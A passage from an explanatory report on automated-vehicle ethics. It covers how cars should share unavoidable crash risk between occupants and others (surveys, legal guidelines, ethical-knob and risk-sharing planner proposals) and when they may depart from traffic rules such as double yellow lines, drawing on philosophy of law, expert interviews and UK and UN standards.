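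The user's share of the responsibility is small, so Kauppinen thinks the sunbather should ideally bear some of the risk too. When only one of them can survive, the software could use a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather. The argument supports putting more of the risk on the user, but it doesn't establish how much more, so a 55 to 45 lottery would also be consistent with it.

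The first premise is weaker for some occupants than for others. A child in the back seat did not choose to make the trip. A blind man in a village without buses may have no reasonable alternative to the car, in which case he would not be responsible by Kauppinen's own test. In a robotaxi, the company that profits from the trip helps to create the risk, but a crash cannot physically harm it. A car that counted all its occupants as liable would treat the child, the blind man and the robotaxi passenger like Jerry, the healthy adult on an outing in Kauppinen's example.

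Telling the students from the marathon runners would be even harder. Human drivers can often tell from people's clothes or manner whether they are drunk, lost or running for their lives, but Kauppinen thinks near-future cars could not. He considers having people take over the driving in places where such judgements matter, and accepts that this would probably cause more accidents in total. Those extra accidents would be a very serious harm, and the gain in fairness would be small, because a human driver with half a second to react will seldom form a considered judgement about anyone's recklessness.

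### Protecting people outside the vehicle

A designer can protect cyclists without deciding who is liable. People on foot or on bicycles are easily hurt and do little damage to others, whereas a car weighs more than a tonne. Santoni de Sio notes that courts already place a high duty of care on drivers because they handle "potentially dangerous weapons", and that this duty covers most harm a careful driver could have prevented, even to negligent pedestrians. He suggests that the duty should be at least as high for automated cars, and the case for this is stronger if they can stop sooner than human drivers.

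This position agrees with Kauppinen's about the sunbather but not about the drunken students. If vulnerability is what matters, the car should try to protect the students as well, but if responsibility matters, they should bear more of the risk. A common worry about protecting reckless people is that pedestrians will learn to step in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop. This would mainly cause delays, which fines or barriers could deal with. Making the car less careful of people who misbehave would also endanger people who only appear to misbehave, such as a toddler or a man with dementia.

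"Outside the vehicle" is also only a rough guide to who needs protection. The driver of an oncoming lorry is outside the vehicle but safer than anyone in it, whereas the reasons for special protection apply to people without a metal shell around them.

Germany is one of the few countries with rules on unavoidable harm. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published twenty guidelines. They put human life above animals and property, and forbid distinctions between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) interprets the guidelines as neither requiring nor prohibiting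 the sacrifice of a few people to protect many. The guidelines do forbid the parties who generate a mobility risk from sacrificing people who are not involved in it, so a car may not swerve into a pedestrian to save its passenger. It is less clear what a car should do if it is already heading for the pedestrian and could save her only by killing its passenger.

The legislature adopted some of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of the interests at stake, with human life first. When it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not further weight those lives by personal characteristics. The section omits the commission's sentence about uninvolved parties. Being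 inside a car is hardly a personal characteristic in the way age is, so the wording neither clearly forbids giving occupants priority nor clearly requires them to bear more of the risk.

### The 2016 survey and its successors

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked what people would want such cars to do. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 Americans, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. Participants read about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing a passenger or a bystander, and rated what the cars should do.

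In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. The third asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they would be to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median answer was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between several algorithms. The algorithm that killed the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car participants would buy themselves.

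The last two surveys were about regulation. Participants were more willing to have the law enforce a sacrifice by an algorithm than by a human driver, but their average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale in both cases. The median likelihood of buying an automated vehicle was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring cars to minimise casualties might lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles.

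The people who gave these answers had never owned such a car, and the questions described the deaths as certain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* criticises experiments of this kind for mostly ignoring the risk of injury. The researchers warned that the gap in willingness to buy reflected opinion at the very start of a public debate and might not last.

Later studies have reproduced parts of the pattern. Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people, mostly young and recruited around a German university, to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who took the passenger's position were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the pedestrian's were the most willing. In all three groups, support for the sacrifice rose with the number of pedestrians it would save. A further experiment using indirect questions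 found no sign that people were only claiming to be self-sacrificing. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) also found a surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice oneself. Their participants were ready to swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives, which would be hard to justify under the German commission's guidelines.

Preferences also differ between countries. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). Most British participants wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while the Japanese participants preferred one that would save pedestrians. The 2016 finding that buyers want to protect themselves may therefore not hold everywhere. In both countries, however, people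 were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose.

### Who chooses the setting?

In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting passengers choose how the car weighs their lives against other people's. Passengers would set an "ethical knob" that runs from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. The manufacturer would only have to build the knob and make sure it worked. One attraction is that responsibility would be easy to trace, because a particular person would have made the choice in advance and without time pressure.

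Another objection to the proposal is that owners would choose their settings without pressure. The law may excuse a driver who harms a stranger to save herself in a moment of terror, but an owner who turns a knob to "egoistic" at the dealership calmly decides to endanger other people. Kauppinen would let users choose to sacrifice themselves but not to guarantee their own survival at the expense of an innocent person. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* adds that if cars could recognise personal features, owners might set them to save people like themselves.

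In the same year, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for one mandatory setting on grounds that even a selfish owner could accept. Suppose that A and B each own a car and are sometimes on foot. If a car minimises harm, its owner faces 1 unit of risk as its occupant and the other person faces none. If it protects its owner, the owner faces none and the other person faces 3, because a pedestrian is much easier to kill than an occupant. The table shows each person's total risk, so lower numbers are better.

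| | B's car minimises harm | B's car protects B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car minimises harm** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 0 |
| **A's car protects A** | A: 0, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Whatever B does, A lowers her own risk by 1 by choosing the protective setting, and the same is true of B. If both choose it, each faces a risk of 3, although each would face only 1 if both chose the harm-minimising setting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can solve it by acting alone. A law that requires the harm-minimising setting leaves both better off.

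The result depends on both people walking about equally often. Suppose A drives almost everywhere and is on foot only a tenth as much. Her risk is 0.3 if both cars are protective, but 1 if both minimise harm. The law would make her worse off, so a mandatory setting is no longer in everyone's interest and needs a different justification for people like her. Fairness can justify it, because protective cars lower her risk only by moving it onto people who walk.

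Gogoll and Müller's argument also assumes that people will buy the cars. If a country's annual road deaths would fall from 1,000 to 100 once every car drove itself, each percentage point of adoption would save about 9 lives a year. If a mandatory harm-minimising setting would prevent 5 of the remaining 100 deaths but lower adoption by one point, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented for as long as adoption stayed lower. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude from a similar worry that offering some choice may be best.

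This matters less for robotaxis than for private cars. A robotaxi passenger does not choose the car's settings and may never think about them, so a mandatory setting is unlikely to put her off. Private buyers might be put off by a headline about cars that kill their owners, but they may hardly notice a rule about how much room to leave a cyclist. A regulator could start with rules of that second kind, because they affect far more journeys.

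### Planners that share out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, tried to turn several of these positions into working software. At each time step, their program generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each one poses to everybody nearby. The estimate of harm depends on mass, speed, the angle of impact and whether the person has a vehicle around them, and leaves out age and sex. The program sets aside any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless no other path is available. If overtaking a cyclist is too dangerous, the car stays behind. It then picks the path with the lowest cost, counting risk, travel time and comfort. The risk part of the cost is:

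*w*₁ × (average risk − responsibility discount) + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (worst possible harm)^γ

The *w*s are weights that somebody has to choose. The first term mostly expresses the equal-weight view. The discount reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for it, though never to zero. The second term favours paths on which people face similar risks, and the third favours paths whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

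To assign responsibility, the program calculates which areas another road user could physically and lawfully reach. If a collision would happen outside those areas, it counts that person as responsible. Such a program would treat the students and the marathon runners the same way. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting the difference between someone who runs into the road carelessly and someone who is fleeing for his life.

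The second term can also favor a path that raises one person's risk and helps nobody. Suppose one path gives the occupant a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 2, while another gives both a risk of 2. With equal weights and the same worst possible harm on both paths, the first path's total is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the second's is 2 + 0 = 2. The program would choose the second because its total is lower, even though it doubles the occupant's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. With two people, the weight on average risk must be more than twice the weight on equality to prevent this. Equal weights also don't give the principles equal influence. If γ is 1, a harm of 0.5 with a probability of one in a thousand adds 0.5 to the third term but counts as a risk of only 0.0005 in the others.

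The researchers ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less risk. In the accidents that occurred in the simulation, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused pedestrians and cyclists similar harm, which the researchers attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility discount out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

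Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the weights should be in real traffic. They hope for a social consensus but also call user choice an important requirement. If owners could choose how much weight their vehicles give to other people's risk, they would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise this planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. For example, a car might overtake a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cut in ahead. The car's sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver does not see the car coming. Their own planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to each nearby road user, and can minimise the car's risk, the others' risk or an average of the two. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions,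 merges and on a motorway.

Minimising the average risk raised the car's own risk by 7 to 9 per cent and lowered the risk for each of the others by 8 to 22 per cent, compared with minimising only the car's risk. Complete altruism produced the highest total risk because it put so much on the car. Minimising the average also made the car drive more assertively when others could predict its movements well. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers were fairly certain what it would do, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider gap behind them.

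The percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because good models of it do not yet exist. Some of the estimated risk their planner reduces comes from other people's uncertainty about the car, which can be high even when a collision is unlikely. Reducing this uncertainty could still prevent crashes, since a startled driver may swerve, but the simulation could not test this because the other vehicles kept to their paths whatever the car did.

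## Moral and legal norms: when should the vehicle follow the rule?

People on the road predict each other largely from rules. A driver approaching a green light doesn't slow down to check that the cross traffic will stop, because she trusts the other drivers to obey their red light. She also knows that many of them speed a little and that cyclists sometimes roll through empty junctions. An automated car shares the road with people who follow some rules exactly, bend others, and expect unwritten courtesies. Its designers have to decide which of these norms the car should follow.

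### Law, custom and moral norms

A *traffic law* is a rule that a public authority has made and can enforce. A *custom* is a practice that local road users follow and expect of each other. A *moral norm* is a standard for how people ought to treat one another, and it can apply where neither law nor custom supports it.

Law and custom conflict when a British driver flashes her headlights to let someone go first. Most drivers understand the gesture, but under the Highway Code, the official guide to road use, a flash should mean only "I am here". An automated car that followed the Code would stay where it was while the other driver waited for it to move.

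At some pedestrian crossings, drivers' customary behavior conflicts with morality. In 2015, Tara Goddard and colleagues reported an experiment in Portland, Oregon, in which Black and white men in identical clothes tried to cross the same street. The Black men waited about a third longer than the white men, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. Few drivers would defend this practice, but a car that learned when to yield by copying human drivers might learn it.

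In South Dakota, none of the crash laws discussed earlier would have required John to stop at the wreck, but morally he plainly ought to have helped.

A designer can look up the law. Software that learns from recordings of how people drive will pick up their customs, whether or not she wants it to. She cannot learn moral norms from either the law or the recordings, so somebody has to judge what those norms require.

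### Can a rule exclude other reasons?

People usually weigh reasons against each other. A driver who wants to get home slows down on an icy road if the ice matters more. Joseph Raz, whose account of norms underlies the far end of the proximity scale, thought that a rule with legitimate authority gives people both a reason to do what it requires and a reason *not to act on* certain other reasons. He called the second an exclusionary reason, and thought that treating the law only as another reason to be weighed leaves out what is special about authority.

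In his example, two people who cannot agree about a debt ask an arbitrator to decide, and she does so after hearing their arguments. Her decision is meant to replace those arguments. If each of them then weighed her decision against the original arguments, there would have been no point in asking her. They would also count those arguments twice, because her decision already reflects them.

A solid line down the middle of a road works similarly. The engineer who had it painted presumably considered how far drivers can see there and how much they dislike sitting behind slow traffic. A driver who accepts the line's authority doesn't treat her own hurry as a reason to cross it, even if she is very late. But the line excludes only the reasons it was meant to settle. If a child runs into her lane, she may swerve across the line, because it wasn't meant to settle what she should do in such an emergency.

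Raz thought that a person should accept a rule as binding if following it would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than her own judgment would. On this view, the law does not have authority over everyone on every subject. An expert pharmacologist, for example, might not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe. Similarly, a car that measures gaps to within a few centimetres might not be bound by some rules about distance. It would still be bound by the rule about which side of the road to drive on, since that rule is useful only because everyone follows it.

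Other philosophers of law, including Heidi Hurd and Donald Regan, have argued that a law is at most *evidence* of what people have reason to do, much as a weather forecast gives someone grounds for taking an umbrella but no duty to take one. Suppose that on 1 in 1,000 stretches of road that look clear to a car's sensors, a hidden oncoming vehicle would make overtaking dangerous. Road engineers have marked 90 per cent of those dangerous stretches with a solid line, and 10 per cent of the others. A solid line then raises the probability of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 112, which is a strong reason to stay in lane. If another car beyond the bend now reports that the road is empty for half a kilometre, the line adds no further evidence and so, on this view, gives no further reason to obey.

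| What a rule does | How the car treats a solid line | What could make the car cross |
|---|---|---|
| Adds weight | As a cost, alongside delay and risk | Any benefit larger than the cost, including enough time saved |
| Excludes other reasons | As having settled whether to overtake | Something the line was not meant to settle, such as a child in the lane |
| Provides evidence | As a sign of danger | Better evidence that the road is clear |

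Strictly speaking, these views are all about the people who design and run the car, because the car itself has no duty to obey anyone.

The evidence view is more demanding than it looks. A law changes the facts as well as indicating them, because other people rely on it. A driver coming round a bend beside a solid line may go a little faster because she expects nobody to cross into her lane. The car has to include her expectation among its reasons, which becomes harder the more information it has that she lacks. It also has to assess whether its own evidence is good enough, even though a sensor that misses an oncoming motorcycle will show an empty road. Someone who holds the evidence view could therefore still build a car that obeys most rules without rechecking them, because rechecking each one would introduce more errors than it removed.

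Raz's view has the opposite problem, since rule-makers also make mistakes. He distinguished between a *great* mistake and a *clear* one. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the error may be tiny, but it is obvious. If the total is off by several thousand, finding the error may take a complete recalculation. One could hold that clearly mistaken rules do not bind, without inviting everyone to redo the rule-maker's reasoning. A lane marking that leads into a concrete barrier is clearly wrong. A speed limit that is 10 km/h too low for the road might be wrong too, but a car could establish this only by repeating the engineer's work, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

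### The cyclist and the double yellow lines

The standard case is a car behind a slow cyclist. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, showed it to experts in a short video. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, the passenger is on her way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The cyclist ahead is going half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing from either side, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty for the moment.

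The stakes depend on how long the cyclist stays in front. If the car was doing 50 km/h and he turns off after a kilometre, the passenger loses 72 seconds. If he is going to the same office, she loses 20 minutes and misses the start of her meeting.

Overtaking also requires a long stretch of empty road. Suppose the car has slowed to 25 km/h. It pulls out 15 metres behind the bicycle, accelerates moderately back to 50 km/h and returns to its lane 15 metres ahead. This takes about seven seconds, during which the car covers roughly 85 metres and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers roughly 95. The oncoming lane therefore has to be empty for at least 180 metres, which leaves no margin for error. The lines are probably there because drivers cannot see that far.

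On the exclusionary view, the passenger's meeting does not count, because the lines were meant to overrule the wish to get past slow traffic. On the evidence view, the car may overtake if it can establish that at least 180 metres are clear. If the law is only one consideration to be weighed among others, the answer depends on how important the meeting is. This seems the least attractive result, since the oncoming driver has no interest in the meeting.

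Some traffic laws already make exceptions for passing slow vehicles. In Great Britain, where such lines are white, a driver may cross a solid one to overtake a cyclist doing 10 miles per hour or less if the road is clear. Ohio lets drivers pass in a no-passing zone if the slower vehicle is travelling at less than half the speed limit and the driver can see far enough ahead. The cyclist in the example, at about 15 miles per hour, is too fast for the British exception. If the car was driving at the speed limit, he is also too fast for Ohio's, because he is going at exactly half the limit. A car programmed never to cross a solid line would still be stricter than the law in both places.

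### What 18 experts said

Suryana and colleagues approached 35 people who work on automated vehicles and interviewed the 18 who agreed, twelve from universities and six from industry. Before showing the video, the interviewer asked what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Six concern norms and society at least in part: rule compliance, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation, fairness, environmental impact and acceptance of the technology. Four have more to do with the drive itself: safety, efficiency, comfort and managing interactions with other road users. The other three, continuous control, transitions of control and vigilance, mostly concern how the car and a human driver share the work.

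The interviewer then asked what would happen next in the video. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others thought the human would take the wheel and overtake, usually to be on time. One said human drivers would find it "stupid" to wait behind a cyclist beside an empty lane.

Some experts also said what the car *should* do. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said explicitly that it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake despite the lines. They paid less attention to the passenger's punctuality than to the effects on everyone else, such as frustration among drivers in the queue, extra emissions, and the harassment a cyclist might feel with a car at his back wheel.

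Most experts treated safety as a condition that the other reasons had to meet, but they disagreed about whether it favoured overtaking. One expected the car to stay behind because overtaking is risky, while another thought it should overtake because disrupted traffic is risky too. Views on the law also changed with the question. One researcher said that cars should follow traffic rules when moral guidance is unclear, but was later among those who favoured crossing the lines.

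Finally, the experts ranked the intentions of three people. One refused, on the grounds that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. The others answered as follows:

| Whose intention | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist, who wants a safe distance | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The road policymaker, who had the lines painted for public safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The passenger, who wants to be on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

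The cyclist ranked clearly first, but that doesn't settle whether the car should cross the lines, because it can keep a safe distance from him either by staying behind or by passing wide. The choice between these manoeuvres depends mainly on whether the policymaker or the passenger takes priority, and the experts were split on that. Since nobody ranked the passenger first, we can infer from the table that 10 experts ranked the policymaker above her and seven ranked her above the policymaker.

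Suryana and colleagues derive a three-part principle from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable people comes first. Obeying the law is the default, but a car may depart from it if the car can fully maintain safety and if obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing discomfort or confusion. Any departure must serve the public, not just the car's occupants.

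The third part rules out crossing the lines for the sake of a meeting. The second part is harder to apply. Overtaking is never perfectly safe, so a strict reading of "fully maintain safety" would forbid every departure from the rule that adds any risk. A looser reading would allow a great many departures, because almost any traffic rule causes somebody discomfort. The cyclist's unease also does not justify overtaking until the car has tried leaving him more room.

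A sample like this can show which considerations come to mind among people who know the technology, but not how common an opinion is among experts, let alone the public. No new category appeared after the 14th interview, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would have added little. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and then through referrals. They describe the participants as coming from seven countries, but their list covers only four, with 17 of the 18 from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. No participant represented regulators, insurers or cyclists as a group.

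When asking about the video, the interviewers asked the experts for predictions and did not directly ask what the car should do. The other 17 experts therefore did not necessarily disagree with the one who said it should stay behind. The experts also imagined different circumstances. Some assumed that a driver could take over, and one assumed that British law applied. Even if the experts had all agreed, that would not have shown that overtaking was right or would lead to fewer injuries.

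### The case for strict compliance

One argument for always obeying the law is that it makes cars predictable. A pedestrian who knows that automated cars always stop at zebra crossings can step out with more confidence. One reply is that people often base their predictions on what drivers usually do, not on the traffic code. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, imagine a driver who gets stuck behind an automated car keeping to a limit he finds absurdly low, and then overtakes dangerously. His frustration is a real problem, but he can still learn to predict the car, because after following such cars a few times he will know exactly what they do.

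A second argument concerns democratic authority. If engineers program a car to do 60 in a 50 zone because most people do, they have in effect raised the limit for their customers. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, building on work by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, object that traffic rules have at least indirect democratic approval, while the engineers are neither elected nor controlled by the public. Police rarely stop anyone for doing 52, and a manufacturer could cite this as evidence that the authorities already tolerate small violations. But the police and the courts decide what to tolerate, and they can become stricter on a particular road after a child has been hurt there. A company with grounds for thinking a limit is too low can present them to the road authority, which can change the limit for everyone.

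The third argument is that a design decision to break a rule applies to every vehicle running the software, whereas a human driver's decision applies only to that driver's car on that occasion. Suppose 1 in 100,000 decisions to cross a solid line is a dangerous mistake. A person who crossed one every week would make such a mistake about once in 1,900 years. A fleet that crossed 2,000 times a day would make one about every 50 days.

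These figures are less damning than they appear, because a large fleet also replaces many human drivers, who might make the mistake more often. But copying does repeat the same error across the fleet. If the map leaves out a dip in the road that can hide an oncoming car, every vehicle will misjudge that spot until somebody corrects the map. Excessive obedience is also repeated, so a fleet that will not cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van will queue behind every such van in the city. The argument is therefore a good reason to test any exception very carefully before release, but it does not show that there should be no exceptions.

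### When may a car break a rule?

Human drivers sometimes break traffic rules justifiably, for instance by swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio set three conditions for this:

- necessity: the driver avoids a substantial risk and has no reasonable lawful way to do so;
- proportionality: the violation is no more serious than avoiding the risk requires;
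- accountability: the driver can and will explain her reasons to a public institution, which can punish her if they are not good enough.

Crossing the double yellow lines to pass the cyclist fails the first condition. Arriving late is hardly a substantial risk, and the car can lawfully avoid any collision by slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. If a lorry is sliding towards the car in its own lane, however, and the car can escape only by crossing the lines, obeying the rule would defeat the rule's purpose.

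Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio doubt that cars of the near future will have the moral sensitivity to tell when a violation is justified, though they do not rule it out later. There is less reason for doubt when the violation would avoid an imminent collision, because recognising one is largely a matter of physics and cars already do it. Judging whether a rule is pointless in the circumstances requires knowing why the rule exists, and this knowledge often isn't available on the road.

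Accountability needs a human, because a driver can tell a judge why she crossed the line, while a car can only supply a record. If an exception was planned, its designer can explain why the software includes it, and the company can preserve the sensor data so that a court can check whether the exception applied. The data is in one respect better than a driver's testimony, because it does not depend on memory of a frightening moment. But if the behaviour emerged from training on millions of examples and no engineer chose it, the company may have a complete record and still be unable to give a reason.

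A legislature can make many departures from the rules legal by writing exceptions into the law, as the British and Ohio rules for slow cyclists do. Such an exception answers the democratic objection, and other drivers can learn to expect the manoeuvre. Exceptions work for situations that recur, like slow cyclists and broken-down vans, while necessity covers emergencies that nobody described in advance.

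### Who should adapt to whom?

Nyholm and Smids describe three ways to make automated cars and human drivers more compatible on the same roads. Designers can make the cars drive more like people. Governments can make people behave more like the cars, for instance by requiring speed limiters or alcohol interlocks in ordinary vehicles. Or manufacturers can automate cars only partly and leave difficult situations to a human driver.

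Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio extend the scheme to pedestrians and cyclists, and find a serious drawback in each approach. Cars that imitate people will also imitate their offences. Mecacci and colleagues even consider cars that rev or edge forward to discourage pedestrians from loitering in the road, though one of the experts interviewed warned against this kind of behaviour because it feels threatening. Asking people to adapt could go as far as wearable devices that buzz when someone steps into danger, which would restrict the freedom and privacy of people who never chose to have automated cars around them. A driver who is handed control in a difficult moment may not be paying attention.

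One proposal is to ask who should control which part of the traffic system, and to let the answer change with the situation. At a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who crosses lawfully has priority over the person in the car. If he stands in the road to hold up traffic, the car still won't hit him, but its user may decide whether to honk or to drive carefully round him. The proposal adds that such a system might permit some speeding where safety is less at risk, for the sake of drivers' freedom. That suggestion fits the proposal's democratic argument only if the road authority has agreed to the higher speed, and in that case the driver is no longer speeding.

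Automated vehicles should do most of the adapting when they encounter pedestrians and cyclists. A European Commission expert group has recommended this, arguing that the vehicles should adjust to vulnerable people rather than expect them to adjust to new dangers. But it is reasonable to ask drivers to change a little. If drivers find it harder to speed because they can't pass automated cars, they lose nothing they were entitled to.

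Anticipating a local custom is different from adopting it. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them, despite having priority. An automated car there should expect this and not accelerate hard into the junction. It should not make the turn itself without a clear signal from the oncoming driver, and even then it would be taking priority that the law gives to someone else. The turn can also surprise a pedestrian who has just started to cross the side street and has not agreed to let the car go first.

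Some local customs are worth adopting. One expert in the study by Suryana and colleagues said that cyclists in the Netherlands generally keep going until a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping out, whereas people in California might find this improper or even immoral. A car that stopped for every Dutch pedestrian near a kerb would confuse the people around it and protect very few. Adopting a custom seems acceptable if it is lawful, the people who bear its risks generally share it, and it helps them coordinate. Many driving habits fail this test, so another expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers do not, while still recognising what those drivers are likely to do.

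The Portland experiment shows why the people who bear the risks matter. Drivers there did not openly agree to make Black pedestrians wait longer, and no written rule allowed it. An engineer who trained a car on their behaviour could remove much of the unfairness by discarding every recording in which a driver illegally failed to yield. Some might remain, because drivers can also treat people differently within the law, for example by braking late or leaving less room. She would therefore have to test how the finished car treats different pedestrians.

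### Current legal standards for driving conduct

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel both safely and legally. The Act defines travelling legally as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This definition allows occasional errors, but it is less clear whether it allows an infraction that a designer planned.

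The Act also requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. It is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

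The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, published in June. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Much of the Code is advice, not law. A driver who ignores the advice commits no offence by doing so, but a court may treat this as evidence that she drove badly. British law therefore already treats some rules the way Hurd and Regan would treat all of them. Under the draft, automated vehicles should follow both the law and the advice.

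Other principles require vehicles to respond to hazards, behave predictably and take particular care around people at greater risk. The draft does not rank its principles, so it leaves open what a car should do when obeying a rule creates a hazard. Under the draft, anyone who uses data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe should take it from comparable places and from drivers who are sober and attentive and "follow traffic rules". A company therefore could not defend a car's speeding by showing that speeding is the local custom.

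The principles are not yet final. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), and the statement will go before Parliament in 2027. The industry body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the standard but wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context, with further guidance. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* reports that the government aims to have the whole framework working in 2027.

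The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle regulations has drafted a similar standard, under which automated driving systems would have to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026, the draft regulation still awaited a vote, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. An earlier UN regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country in which they are driving.

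The UN has also published models of how a competent and careful driver reacts when, for example, another car cuts in or brakes. Suryana and colleagues point out that these situations are ethically simple because everyone benefits if the car avoids the crash. The models don't settle the case of the cyclist, where the car can avoid a crash by waiting and the dispute is over whether it has to wait.

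In California, an ordinary traffic ticket goes to the driver, so police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. A state law passed in 2024 allows officers, from July 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice identifies a company that has to answer for the violation, but the officer still cannot tell whether the car broke the rule by mistake or because its designers had decided that it should. The department would need the company's records to find out.

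## Ranking and weighing reasons that conflict

Suppose a designer wants her car to obey the law by default, help accident victims and serve its owner's goals. She still has to decide what it does when it can't do all three. She could rank the reasons, so that a higher one always overrides a lower one. She could score every possible manoeuvre by how well it serves each reason and pick the one with the best total. Or she could set limits that no manoeuvre may cross and weigh the reasons only within them. Researchers in Delft have published an example of each approach.

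### The two-rule algorithm

The ranking that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch uses nothing but the proximity scale:

1. The car responds to a proximal reason if, and only if, that reason does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, the car responds to the most proximal.

The algorithm prioritizes proximal reasons where possible because they are more detailed. For example, a driver's steering along the road home gives the car far more guidance than her plan to go home.

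For most of Lucy's drive through the fog, her steering was consistent with her plan to get home safely, and no regulation forbade manual driving. The car therefore followed her steering. At the wreck, driving straight on conflicted with the plan, so the algorithm discarded the steering, which left the plan as the most proximal reason. The plan did not specify whether to pass the wreck on the left or the right, so the software had to choose a path that nobody had intended.

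John's pressing the accelerator was consistent with his plan to go home, but both conflicted with the more distal obligation to rescue the victims. The algorithm discarded both, and the car stopped. It would have stopped even if John had urgently needed to get home and the victims had needed little help, because the algorithm compares only the positions of reasons on the scale.

Taken literally, the rules also let a defeated reason block others. If a delay counts as a conflict, Lucy's decision to pull over after the wreck conflicts with her more distal plan to go home, so the car would ignore her steering even though the obligation to help has already defeated that plan. The car would still stop because of the obligation, but its software would choose where. A designer could fix this by considering the most distal reasons first and letting a reason block others only if nothing has defeated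 it. She would also have to define a conflict, since the two rules don't define one.

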